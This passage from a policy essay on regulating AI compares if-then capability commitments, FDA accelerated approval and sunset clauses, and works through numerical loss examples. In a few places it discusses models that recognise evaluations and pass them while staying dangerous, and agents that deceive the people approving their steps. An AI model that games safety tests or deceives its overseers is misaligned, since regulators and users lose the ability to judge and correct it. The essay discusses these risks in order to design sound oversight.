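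The proposal also depends on safety research, because it combines a capability threshold with a readiness condition. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. It is easier to agree on a model's perplexity than on the milestone, which needs the kind of maturity test that interpretability still lacks. If the research stalls, companies will have to choose, as Anthropic did, between stopping while rivals continue and revising the promise.

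### When the danger comes before the safeguard

If-then rules work well when people disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects dangerous agents next year will expect the safeguards to start then, while someone who expects them in thirty years will expect developers to run a few tests and carry on. Karnofsky presents this as a compromise that both could accept without first persuading each other.

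The rule is much less certain to work when the safeguard depends on unfinished research. Suppose a legislature compares an if-then rule for autonomous agents with restricting all of them from today, at a loss of 20 in lost business. Under the if-then rule, the tests cost 1 if dangerous agents never arrive. If they arrive and a safeguard is ready, the loss is 5. If they arrive and no safeguard is ready, stopping them costs 20, but letting them run costs 1,000. These numbers are invented. Let d be the probability that dangerous agents arrive, and w the probability that the government gives in and lets them run without a safeguard. If there is an even chance that a safeguard will be ready, the expected loss under the if-then rule is

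(1 − d) × 1 + d × [0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (20 + 980w)]

| Chance that the government gives in (w) | The if-then rule beats restricting all agents if d is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 7% |

If the government is certain to enforce the stop, the if-then rule is better no matter how likely the danger is. The legislature again needs a forecast of AI progress if there is a 10% chance that the government will give in. This comparison assumes that a restriction already in force would hold. It seems likely to hold better than a new one, because the if-then rule requires the government to stop a finished product that customers are waiting for, when a foreign company may be about to release its own.

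A drafter can lower w by naming a second safeguard that already exists. For the agent, the statute might read:

"If a developer cannot show that an agent is unable to break into well-defended computer systems, a person shall approve each consequential step the agent takes, and the developer shall keep the agent off the open internet. These duties continue until the regulator certifies a method that reliably finds hidden mechanisms in the agent's model."

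If a clause requires a person to approve an agent's steps once the model has a certain ability, developers can comply even if interpretability fails. The agent would be slower and less useful, but the developer could still sell it for some purposes, so there should be less pressure to abandon the rule than if it required the developer to stop completely. Approval will not be enough if the model can deceive the people who approve its steps, or if anyone who steals the weights can use them to make a weapon. In those cases the clause has to require the developer to stop, and the legislature should say so before a company has spent billions of dollars on the model.

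Capability thresholds help little with the applicant screener. A weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, and the harm builds up over thousands of small decisions. Karnofsky says if-then commitments are not suited to harms that accumulate this way. The number of people a screener ranks is a better trigger, because an employer can count its applicants without knowing how the model works.

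## Provisional approval in drug law, and what it would mean for AI

Sometimes a regulator has to rule on a product before the decisive research is finished. It can refuse the product, allow it, or allow it provisionally, on condition that the company completes the research. American drug regulators have used the provisional option since 1992 and European ones since 2006, so there is a long record of what companies and officials do when a product is on sale before anyone has proved that it works.

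### How accelerated approval works

To get ordinary approval for a drug in the United States, a company has to show that patients who take it feel better, function better or live longer. For a slow disease this can take many years. In 1992, with people dying of AIDS while trials ran, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a faster procedure, called accelerated approval. It has five steps:

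1. A company has a drug for a serious or life-threatening disease. The FDA considers how severe and how rare the disease is, and whether patients have another treatment.
2. The company tests the drug's effect on a surrogate endpoint. For cancer drugs this is often whether tumours shrink.
3. If the FDA finds that the effect is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", it may approve the drug, and doctors can prescribe it.
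4. The company runs a confirmatory trial, which is supposed to measure the benefit itself.
5. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, gives officials a lot of discretion. The FDA "may" withdraw a drug whose trial has failed, but does not have to. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, a 2025 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), points out that neither the law nor the FDA defines how likely "reasonably likely" is.

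Surrogates can mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. But when a trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the patients taking the drugs were more than twice as likely to die.

The European Union's version is the conditional marketing authorisation. The company must show that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far, that it can probably supply the missing data, that the drug meets an unmet need, and that having the drug now is worth the risk of incomplete data. The authorisation lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it each time.

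Formally, a provisional American approval continues until the FDA ends it, while a European one ends after a year unless the European Commission renews it. In practice the difference has been smaller. The EU granted 30 conditional authorisations in the first ten years and revoked none of them. A drug also stays on the market while officials consider its renewal. In September 2023 the EU's expert committee advised against renewing Translarna, a drug for the fatal muscle disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after a required trial had failed to confirm its benefit. The company asked for a second opinion, the Commission sent the advice back for reconsideration, and the drug kept its authorisation until March 2025, more than ten years after it was first granted. Still, European officials had to reconsider the drug every year, whereas American officials decide for themselves whether to reconsider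 one.

### What happened to the drugs

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug in one kind of cancer and each with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%) and neither for 19. The other seven had no results yet. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to ordinary approval.

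The FDA could do so because it often accepted another surrogate as confirmation. Of 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, only 19 relied on longer survival. Most of the rest relied on tumour shrinkage or on how long patients lived before their cancer got worse, and one followed a negative trial. AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a cancer research association's summary, quotes Cliff's warning that the FDA "relinquishes significant leverage" when it converts an approval, because it then becomes harder to get further trials finished or withdraw the drug. Larger or longer trials might find benefits that these trials missed.

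Counting approvals treats a drug that saves thousands of lives the same as one that hardly anybody takes. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates what early access did for patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. About 179,000 of them received a cancer drug during its provisional period between 2012 and 2020. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life, which cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year gained. Only 45% received a drug that lengthens survival, and three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the years gained.

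These totals come from a model with strong assumptions, for example about which cancer each patient had. But the totals suggest that the case for provisional approval depends on a few very good products. If a regulator had made all 90 wait for proof, Medicare would have saved a lot of money, but some patients would have lost years of life.

Companies are often slow to deliver the proof. According to HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the FDA's drug centre had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, and 104 of them had unfinished confirmatory trials. Thirty-five of those had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials more than five years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health insurance programmes, spent over $18 billion on the drugs with late trials between 2018 and 2021.

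### Makena, 2011 to 2023

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. The FDA approved it in February 2011, mainly because of one trial in which fewer women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks. Babies born later are usually healthier, so the agency considered it reasonably likely that the drug would improve babies' health. The trial was not designed to test this and did not show it.

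The confirmatory trial enrolled 1,708 women, nearly four times as many as the first. Its results came in 2019 and showed that Makena had no significant effect on deaths and serious illness among newborns, or on early births, the surrogate. An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, but the company refused to take the drug off the market.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and the company requests a hearing nine days later |
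| August 2021 | The FDA agrees to hold a hearing |
| October 2022 | The hearing takes place over three days |
| January 2023 | The presiding officer recommends withdrawal |
| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and its generic copies |

*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes the arguments. Covis, which by then owned Makena, said the second trial had failed because it enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States. It wanted to keep selling the drug to a high-risk group while it ran another trial. Its evidence for that group came from 87 of the 1,708 women, chosen after the results were known. FDA scientists found no benefit in any of the groups the trial's designers had specified in advance.

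Covis also argued that a new trial would be easier to run with Makena on the market. Most of the committee disagreed. The patient representative said that if the drug were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than join a trial. The committee voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not verified a benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during another study. One member, Dr Ellenberg, said "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work," but added that the evidence did not prove Makena useless.

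According to Fortune (2023), the FDA had never before formally forced a drug with this kind of approval off the market. In earlier cases, companies had given in once the agency made its intention clear. (In 2011 it had revoked the approval of the cancer drug Avastin for breast cancer, but Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers.)

### Aduhelm, 2019 to 2024

Biogen tested its Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in two identical trials that measured how fast patients' thinking declined. It stopped both in 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The final data then showed slower decline in one trial but not in the other. Biogen and the FDA spent months analysing the results together. Fortune (2022) reports that congressional investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them in one year.

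The FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether the positive trial of Aduhelm was primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. Aduhelm appeared to reduce amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, so the FDA instead treated the plaques as a surrogate and granted accelerated approval in June 2021. It had never asked the advisers to vote on accelerated approval, and three of them resigned. The FDA's statistical reviewer had also objected that the trials were designed to test patients' decline, not the plaques.

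Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year, which the investigators called "unjustifiably high," according to Fortune (2022). In 2022 Medicare limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, which "doomed the drug's market potential," according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). In January 2024 Biogen (2024) announced that it was giving up Aduhelm to move resources to a newer drug, and said it had no safety or efficacy concerns. It also ended the confirmatory trial, whose results were due to the FDA by 2030, so patients will probably never learn whether Aduhelm helped them.

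Plaque removal may have been a better surrogate than the critics thought. Biogen's newer drug, lecanemab, also removes plaques, and it won ordinary approval in 2023 after a trial showed slower decline, although the difference was less than half a point on an 18-point scale. But the FDA chose the surrogate for Aduhelm after seeing disappointing results on the measure it had planned to use, and an agency that can choose its measure after seeing the results will usually find one that looks good.

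A lenient approval can also lower the standard for later ones. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy because it slightly raised the level of a muscle protein. The agency's review team thought the increase was too small to predict a benefit, and its advisers voted 8 to 6 against. The head of the drug centre overruled the team, arguing partly that the company would otherwise run out of money for research. Between 2019 and 2021 the FDA approved three similar drugs. HHS OIG reports that a reviewer of one of these drugs saw no clear evidence that it met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

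### Why withdrawal is slow, and what Congress changed

A company that contests a withdrawal can keep selling the drug until the dispute ends, so delay is profitable even if the company expects to lose. The agency has to spend staff time on a drug it has already reviewed. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* mentions a complaint by Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's head of cancer drugs, that contested withdrawals keep reviewers from working on other medicines. Patients who believe a drug has helped them will testify for it, as some did for Makena. Most of the people who would benefit from its removal are future patients, who don't yet know that the decision will affect them.

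In December 2022, on the same day that its investigators published their report on Aduhelm, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. The timing matters because patients who can get a prescription have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. The FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) proposes to count a trial as under way if it has a realistic completion date, has made enough progress to meet that date, and has started enrolling patients. The agency might require full enrolment for some drugs, and would make exceptions for some rare diseases and for outbreaks that have not happened yet. The FDA still listed this guidance as a draft in May 2026.

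The reform also shortened the withdrawal procedure. The old statute, as printed in the U.S. Code (2013), guaranteed the company an opportunity for a hearing. Now the company gets notice, an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment. The company can still ask for an advisory committee if none has advised on the withdrawal. But Congress set no deadline for the FDA's decision and still doesn't require the agency to withdraw approval.

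It is too early to measure the reform's effect. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that confirmatory trials finished faster if they had started before approval, but companies may start trials early when they already expect a drug to succeed. Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal had fallen from 9.9 to 3.6 years before the reform could have had much influence. Part of that fall may be an artefact, since a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years by 2023.

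The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA go further by specifying which applications must go to a new internal council that oversees accelerated approval. The FDA refused, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026.

### A safety test as a surrogate

For an AI model, the surrogate would be something a regulator can check before release, such as a safety evaluation or an interpretability result. The outcome would be how the model behaves in use.

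Suppose 1,000 models apply for approval and half of them are safe. The test passes 90% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones. It therefore approves 450 safe models and 150 unsafe ones, so a quarter of the approved models are unsafe. The result depends heavily on which models apply:

| Share of applicants that are safe | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Share of approved models that are unsafe |
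|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 60 | 8% |
| 50% | 450 | 150 | 25% |
| 20% | 180 | 240 | 57% |

A second test helps only if it catches unsafe models that the first one misses. If half of the applicants are safe and the second test has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, 405 safe models and 45 unsafe ones pass both, and the unsafe share falls to 10%. If both tests miss the same models, for instance because those models recognise when they are being tested, the share stays at 25%.

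A 25% failure rate would be lower than the rate for cancer drugs in Liu and colleagues' study, where about half of the approvals with results showed no gain in survival or quality of life. But doctors can compare tumour shrinkage with survival across decades of trials, and even there Naci and colleagues describe the association as weak to moderate. No regulator has a similar record for AI. A regulator could start one by storing every model's test results and later matching them with incidents, but it would need data on many models for the comparison to be informative.

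Training can also stop a model from misbehaving in evaluations, as the heart drugs stopped irregular heartbeats, without removing whatever makes the model dangerous. This is another reason to keep some tests secret from developers.

### What the follow-up is worth

For the applicant screener, the loss under the conditional rule when debiasing fails was 4 + 8q, where q is the chance that the regulator certifies the failed fix. That assumed nobody ever discovered the mistake. Suppose a follow-up study exposes it and the regulator withdraws the certificate after T years of a ten-year period, with the losses spread evenly over those years. The expected loss becomes

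4 + 8q × T/10

With q at 30%, as in the example, the loss is 6.4 if the mistake lasts all ten years and about 4.7 if it lasts three. Provisional approval therefore needs prompt withdrawal as well as a good test. Makena's approval lasted twelve years, longer than the ten-year period in the example.

The follow-up study is much less useful for the autonomous agent, because a single failure could cause the whole loss of 1,000 before the study reveals the mistake.

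A confirmatory study of the screener is feasible. Employers could assign applications at random to the screener or to human readers, and an independent laboratory could compare which applicants got interviews. Employers would also have to interview a small random sample of the people the screener rejected, to estimate how many good applicants it had missed. One employer with 4,000 applications would have too little data to detect a gap of two percentage points reliably, so the supplier would need several employers to take part. As with drugs, the regulator should require the study to start before granting the permit.

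But the screener would probably not qualify for accelerated approval if it were a drug, because employers can use human readers instead. A sensible permit would copy Medicare's treatment of Aduhelm and allow the screener only at employers that take part in the study. Fewer employers would then depend on the product if the study failed, and the supplier would have less income to spend on fighting a withdrawal.

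### Should frontier models need approval?

Under approval regulation, a company may not release a product until a regulator agrees. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for "earnest consideration" of this approach for frontier models. It lists three urgent recommendations and four more that governments should pursue before they apply it.

The best argument for requiring approval is that companies produce evidence when they cannot sell without it. American drug law did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Officials then reviewed more than 3,400 products that the FDA had approved for safety alone, and by 1984 had found about 1,050 of them ineffective. Doctors had prescribed those products for years without noticing. Customers of AI companies are no better able to notice a hidden flaw in a model. Approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to produce better evidence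 to sell sooner.

However, the FDA can demand a randomised trial because statisticians know how to run one, whereas a regulator of frontier models would have to rely on tests that cannot yet rule out hidden dangers. It might refuse nearly everything, or approve nearly everything and give the public false confidence. A member of the Makena committee worried about false confidence, saying that leaving the drug on sale would imply the FDA had found no benefit and allowed it anyway.

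An approval agency can also grow too close to the companies it regulates, as the congressional investigators thought had happened with Aduhelm. This risk would be greater for frontier models, because the agency would depend on a handful of companies for experts and computers. A long application also costs small developers more relative to their size, so requiring approval could protect the biggest companies from competition.

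Approval at release would also come too late to prevent harm during internal use, such as the Hugging Face break-in. A drug company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, long before it can sell the drug. An AI law could similarly require developers to get permission before they give a new model access to their servers or the internet.

### How models differ from drugs

A drug trial can compare similar patients who did and did not take the drug, but nobody can compare similar worlds with and without a powerful agent. Thousands of copies of one model are also not equivalent to thousands of separate patients, because the copies may all fail in the same situation. AI regulators do have the advantage that data on ordinary failures accumulate quickly. An agent that takes a million actions a day takes 30 million in a month. If none of them goes wrong, a regulator can be 95% confident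 that the failure rate is below one in ten million, as long as conditions stay the same and somebody would have noticed a failure. But this record is little evidence of how the agent would behave if it got an unusual opportunity to cause harm.

An AI product can also change after approval. A pill approved in 2011 contains the same molecule in 2023, but a developer may retrain a model or give it new tools every few weeks. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA has approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, so regulators have some experience with software. But most of those devices do one narrow job, while an update to a general-purpose agent can change what it can do.

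Because AI models are replaced so often, developers could also easily escape the follow-up study. Confirming a cancer drug's benefit takes about three years after accelerated approval, according to the FDA's draft guidance, and a frontier model may be obsolete long before that. Its developer could abandon the study and move on to a successor, as Biogen did. The developer should therefore still have to finish the study, and the regulator should not approve the successor until it has the data on the earlier model.

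Withdrawal also works differently for AI. When FDA withdrew Makena, it acknowledged that some of the drug was already in circulation, but those doses would be used up or expire. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep copying them indefinitely. A provisional permit therefore makes sense only for a model that runs on computers the developer controls, where the developer can switch it off. Publishing the weights should require final approval, because the regulator couldn't withdraw the model afterward.

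Finally, a patient can usually decide whether an uncertain drug is worth the risk. Makena was an exception, because women who took it also exposed their unborn children, and one study raised the possibility of cancer in those children later in life. With AI, it is normal for the risk to fall on people who didn't choose it. Job applicants are harmed by the errors of a screener the employer chose, and the owner of a hacked database never agreed to anyone's use of an agent. An employer could at least tell applicants that the screener has only a provisional permit and let them ask for a human reader. The database owner has no such choice, so the agent's permit should require its developer to carry insurance for damage to outsiders and to have a person approve consequential steps until the follow-up is complete.

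## Sunset clauses

A legislature can add a sunset clause to a law, which ends the law or a power it grants on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Conditional drug authorisations in the European Union work in a similar way, ending after a year unless officials renew them. With a sunset clause, supporters of a law have to win another vote to keep it, whereas a permanent law stays in force until its opponents win a vote to repeal it.

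*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that this default is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws. It has large effects because passing legislation is difficult. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each support a law with independent probability 0.8. A renewal needs all three, so it succeeds with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. If the law were permanent, repeal would require all three to oppose it, which has probability 0.2³, or 0.8%.

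| Chance that each body supports the law | Temporary law continues | Permanent law continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 51% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 49% |

A sunset clause is good at removing laws that hardly anyone wants, but it would also end about half of the laws that most politicians support. If three bodies must each approve a renewal, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the law has a 51% chance of being renewed. In practice the three bodies tend to agree when one party controls them all, which brings that chance closer to 80%. But a law that expires every three years needs three renewals in a decade, and with a 51% chance each time, it has only a 13% chance of getting all three.

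### Four things that can expire

What happens in a deadlock depends on what the clause ends. These examples are invented.

| What expires in 2030 | Example | If the legislature cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| A duty | A person must approve an agent's consequential steps | Agents work unsupervised |
| An exemption | Small suppliers need not test their applicant screeners for bias | Small suppliers have to start testing |
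| An agency's power | The regulator may certify technical fixes and fine companies | Nobody can issue a certificate or a fine |
| A ban on state laws | States may not regulate the development of AI models | States can regulate again |

The effect of ending an agency's power depends on the rest of the statute. A statute might require a person to approve an AI agent's steps until the regulator certifies an interpretability method. If the regulator's power to certify expires before then, the restriction never ends. If its power to fine expires, and fines are the only reason companies obey the restriction, they could start ignoring it the next day.

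### What legislators might learn by the expiry date

Gersen expects temporary laws to produce better decisions when legislators are very uncertain. By the renewal date they know more, and if a recent disaster frightened them into overreacting, they have had time to calm down. Lobbyists have more reason to be honest, because they will need the same legislators again in a few years. An expiry date also puts the subject back on the agenda. In 1992, expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of about 56% of congressional committee chairs.

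The legal scholar Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen accepts that legislators may ignore what they learn. For example, Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás favors experimental laws, in which a legislature applies a new rule to part of the population for a limited time, evaluates the results, and then decides whether to extend the rule to everyone. For the applicant screener, a state could allow machine ranking in some counties and require human readers in the others. Without a comparison group, legislators at the renewal date may not be able to tell what the law did.

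Gersen also warns that companies may behave differently because they know a law is temporary, and this applies to experiments as well. Suppose a debiasing programme would cost a screener supplier $30 million and save it $8 million a year in wages for people who read applications. Under a permanent restriction, the programme pays for itself in less than four years. Under a three-year restriction, it saves only $24 million, so the supplier pays the readers and waits for the law to expire. Legislators then see that the law has produced no better screeners and let it lapse, although a longer law might have worked.

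He thinks temporary laws are more informative when legislators are waiting for outside research that doesn't depend on how companies respond to the law. University research on debiasing might meet that condition, but interpretability research on frontier models mostly doesn't, because developers control access to the models and a restriction that is about to end gives them less reason to pay for the research.

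### Expiry dates as a way to win votes

Legislators often add an expiry date just to get a bill passed. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) describes a study by Fagan and Bilgel of 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress. About 13% of the bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. Some of that gap may exist because Congress puts time limits on bills it has to pass anyway, such as spending bills. Using a model that assumes temporary bills are easier to pass, Fagan and Bilgel estimate that an expiry date raises a bill's chance of passing by about 60%.

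Underhill and Ayres tested whether expiry clauses raise support for laws among 1,639 American adults. Each read about a conservative, liberal or neutral law on drug overdoses or the health of people with Medicaid. The law was permanent, expired on a set date, or expired depending on an evaluation. Expiry clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The participants were members of the public in 2019, so the result may not hold for legislators voting on AI.

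### How often American states end anything

In the 1970s many American states began sunset reviews, in which an agency or licensing board closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Staff or auditors first study the agency and recommend what to do. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collects results from eleven states, mostly from 2005 to 2014.

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws ended | Share ended |
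|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Seven other states | 76 | 5 | 7% |
| Total | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio reviews many small boards and ad hoc committees, and excluding it lowers the share to about 11%. Renewal often comes with changes. In a small, unscientific sample of fifteen reviews, legislatures renewed five boards or laws much as they were, renewed seven with significant changes or recommendations, abolished two, and postponed a decision on one. Abolishing a board doesn't always end its work. Maryland closed its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and gave the work to a committee of the nursing board.

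These reviews take a lot of staff time. A Nevada study estimated that Texas had saved $27 for every dollar it spent on them over 27 years, but another study found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. According to a survey that Underhill and Ayres cite, twelve states had dropped their reviews by 1990 because of the cost, intense lobbying and disappointment at how few agencies closed. The state record suggests that a review with a deadline can lead to useful repairs, but it is weaker evidence about whether a legislature would make a good decision on an AI law with billions of dollars at stake.

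### A surveillance power that lapsed over an appointment

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date, and each renewal has set a new one. Congress has generally changed the law through these renewals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act*. In the 2024 renewal, for example, Congress wrote into law the procedures that FBI staff must follow before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI already had such procedures, so the renewal probably explains only part of the fall.

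The 2024 renewal of Section 702 ran until 20 April 2026, and Congress then moved the expiry date to 12 June. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that another extension failed in the Senate on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats. The House failed to pass an extension six days later, and Section 702 expired for the first time.

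An expiry date gives opponents something to bargain with, and they may use it in a dispute about something else. A US surveillance power lapsed even though nobody had found it useless. Bloomberg Law's *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power* (2026) explains that Democrats were blocking an extension because President Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator they considered a loyalist, the acting director of national intelligence.

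Surveillance has continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so agencies can keep collecting until about March 2027. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the power through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

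An AI law with an expiry date should have a similar transition clause. Then, if the duty to supervise agents accidentally lapsed during a dispute over an appointment, the conditions on agents already in use would continue for another year, giving legislators time to restore the duty.

### Assault weapons and drug fees

In 1994 Congress banned the sale of certain semi-automatic weapons and large magazines for ten years, and told the attorney general to study the effect on crime. In 2004 the Senate added an extension of the ban to another bill, then rejected that bill. President Bush had said he would sign an extension, but the House never voted on one, and the ban ended that September.

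In a 2004 study for the Justice Department, Christopher Koper's team concluded that it was too early to judge the federal assault weapons ban's effect on gun crime, partly because Americans could keep and resell the large magazines they already owned. Ten years had seemed long enough in 1994, but this exemption delayed the effect researchers were trying to measure.

Renewal goes differently when a powerful industry needs the law, as American drug fees show. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees to employ reviewers, and in return the agency commits to deadlines for its decisions. The law expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time, most recently until September 2027. The fees pay for well over half of the agency's drug review work, so if the law lapsed, many reviewers would lose their jobs and companies would be left waiting for decisions. In 2017 the FDA's commissioner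 warned that he might have to send layoff notices to thousands of staff, and Congress passed the renewal that August.

Because Congress is certain to renew the fee law, the renewal bill is a convenient place to add other changes. In 2022 the House added reforms of accelerated approval to its renewal bill. Congress left them out to pass the renewal on time, then passed reforms that December. The drawback is that the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the companies that pay the fees. An AI regulator funded this way would negotiate every five years with a handful of developers that could threaten its budget.

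### Expiry dates in federal AI bills

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. Two senators negotiated a five-year version, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. That September, Senator Ted Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total.

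The next major attempt to preempt state AI laws had a shorter term of three years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. During the three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The 269-page draft would also require audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would also extend an expiring 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks until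 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

In July, members of both parties introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). House committees had approved eleven AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

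A three-year ban on state AI laws could last much longer than three years. The states would get their powers back if Congress deadlocked, but Congress has extended a ban like this before. In 1998 it stopped states from introducing taxes on internet access for three years. Gersen quotes a senator who was already calling it a "supposedly temporary law" in 2003. Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

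If Congress passes a ban on state AI laws, the federal duties that replace those laws should last at least as long as the ban. Otherwise, the duties could expire while states are still barred from regulating frontier developers.

### A date or a finding

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier recommends sunset clauses for AI laws because technology can make a sensible rule absurd. American truck drivers who stop at the roadside have to put out warning triangles, so a company with driverless trucks might have to employ somebody to ride along and do it. Frazier admits that sunset clauses often disappoint. The evaluation of the law may leave out important information, and a vague clause leaves companies unsure whether the law will last. He suggests that universities agree on criteria in advance and do the evaluations.

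Even with better evaluation, research may not finish before a restriction expires. Suppose interpretability has a 15% chance of maturing each year. The chance that it is still immature after T years is 0.85ᵀ, which is 61% after three years, 44% after five and 20% after ten. If the restriction on agents expires after three years, it will more likely than not expire too early. A ten-year date makes that much less likely, but if the research succeeds in the second year, developers face eight years of needless supervision.

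Underhill and Ayres suggest a conditional sunset, under which a law lapses unless an evaluation shows that it works. After a favourable evaluation, the law can either stay in force automatically or lapse unless the legislature renews it. The automatic version suits a divided legislature better, because a successful law survives without another vote.

A safety rule should not lapse by default, because the protection then disappears if the evaluator runs out of money or can't reach a conclusion. The ban on agents described earlier avoids this problem because it stays in force until it is lifted. A calendar date does have the advantage that nobody can argue about whether it has arrived. A developer can dispute a finding for years, or persuade a regulator to make one too early.

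### Letting permission expire

The most serious objection to sunset clauses in AI law is that they remove protection even if the technical fix has failed. For example, employers would hardly notice the end of a restriction on AI hiring screeners if debiasing had worked, but if it had failed, applicants would lose their only protection against biased screening.

A legislature can address this by letting the permission to use a screener expire instead of the restriction. Suppose the expiry date comes three years into a ten-year period, the legislature is deadlocked, and losses build up evenly. If debiasing fails, the invented losses from the earlier regret table give an average loss of (3 × 3 + 7 × 12)/10 = 9.3 when the restriction expires, but 5.7 when the permission expires, the same as with the three-year backstop date in the earlier example.

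| What expires after three years | Loss if the fix works | Loss if the fix fails | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restriction | 3.1 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| The permission | 5.9 | 5.7 | 4.9 |

An expiring permission has the smaller maximum regret, and the lower expected loss whenever the chance that debiasing works is below about 56%. It is still worse than the conditional rule with a perfect test, whose largest regret was 2. It also allows three years of use before anyone has shown that the fix works. That would be reckless for the autonomous agent, which should get permission only after its developer has passed the test. That permission should then expire. A clause for both systems might read:

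"A certificate expires three years after the regulator issues it. The regulator may renew it only if the product passes a new test under the current standard. If the regulator has not decided whether to renew it by that date, people shall again decide on applications or approve the agent's steps."

Employers that have dismissed their recruiters and rely on AI screening tools will press the regulator to renew every certificate. Certifying each product separately makes it easier to refuse renewal, because an employer whose tool loses its certificate can switch to a competing one. If one permission covered the whole industry, ending it would disrupt every employer at once, so few governments would be willing to do it.

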